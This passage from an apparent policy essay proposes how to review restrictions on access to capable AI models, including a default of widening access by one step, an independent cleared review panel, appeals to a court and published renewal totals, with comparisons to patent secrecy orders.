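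If nobody decides in time, access should widen by one step. It should not jump to open weights, because nobody can recall them, whereas a regulator can quickly withdraw a licence. A default in favour of access would also give developers and officials a reason to produce their evidence on time. By contrast, a patent secrecy order needs only a yearly renewal to stay in force, and the inventor has to find a way to end it.

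The rule should name the reviewer, so that people know whom to ask and whom to blame. Panel members need security clearances, their own technical staff and funding that does not come from the developer. They should also have no use for the withheld capability. That counts against the NSA, which could use a hacking model for spying. An excluded applicant should be able to request an early review by showing that an equivalent is already available, as the defence tried to do with the Los Alamos report. The applicant should also be able to appeal to a court whose judges can read the secret evidence.

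The panel can still fall into renewing restrictions out of habit, so it should publish how many it has reviewed and how many it has renewed. It could do this without revealing any secrets, since the patent office already publishes similar totals. Outsiders know how rarely the office's orders end only because it publishes those totals.
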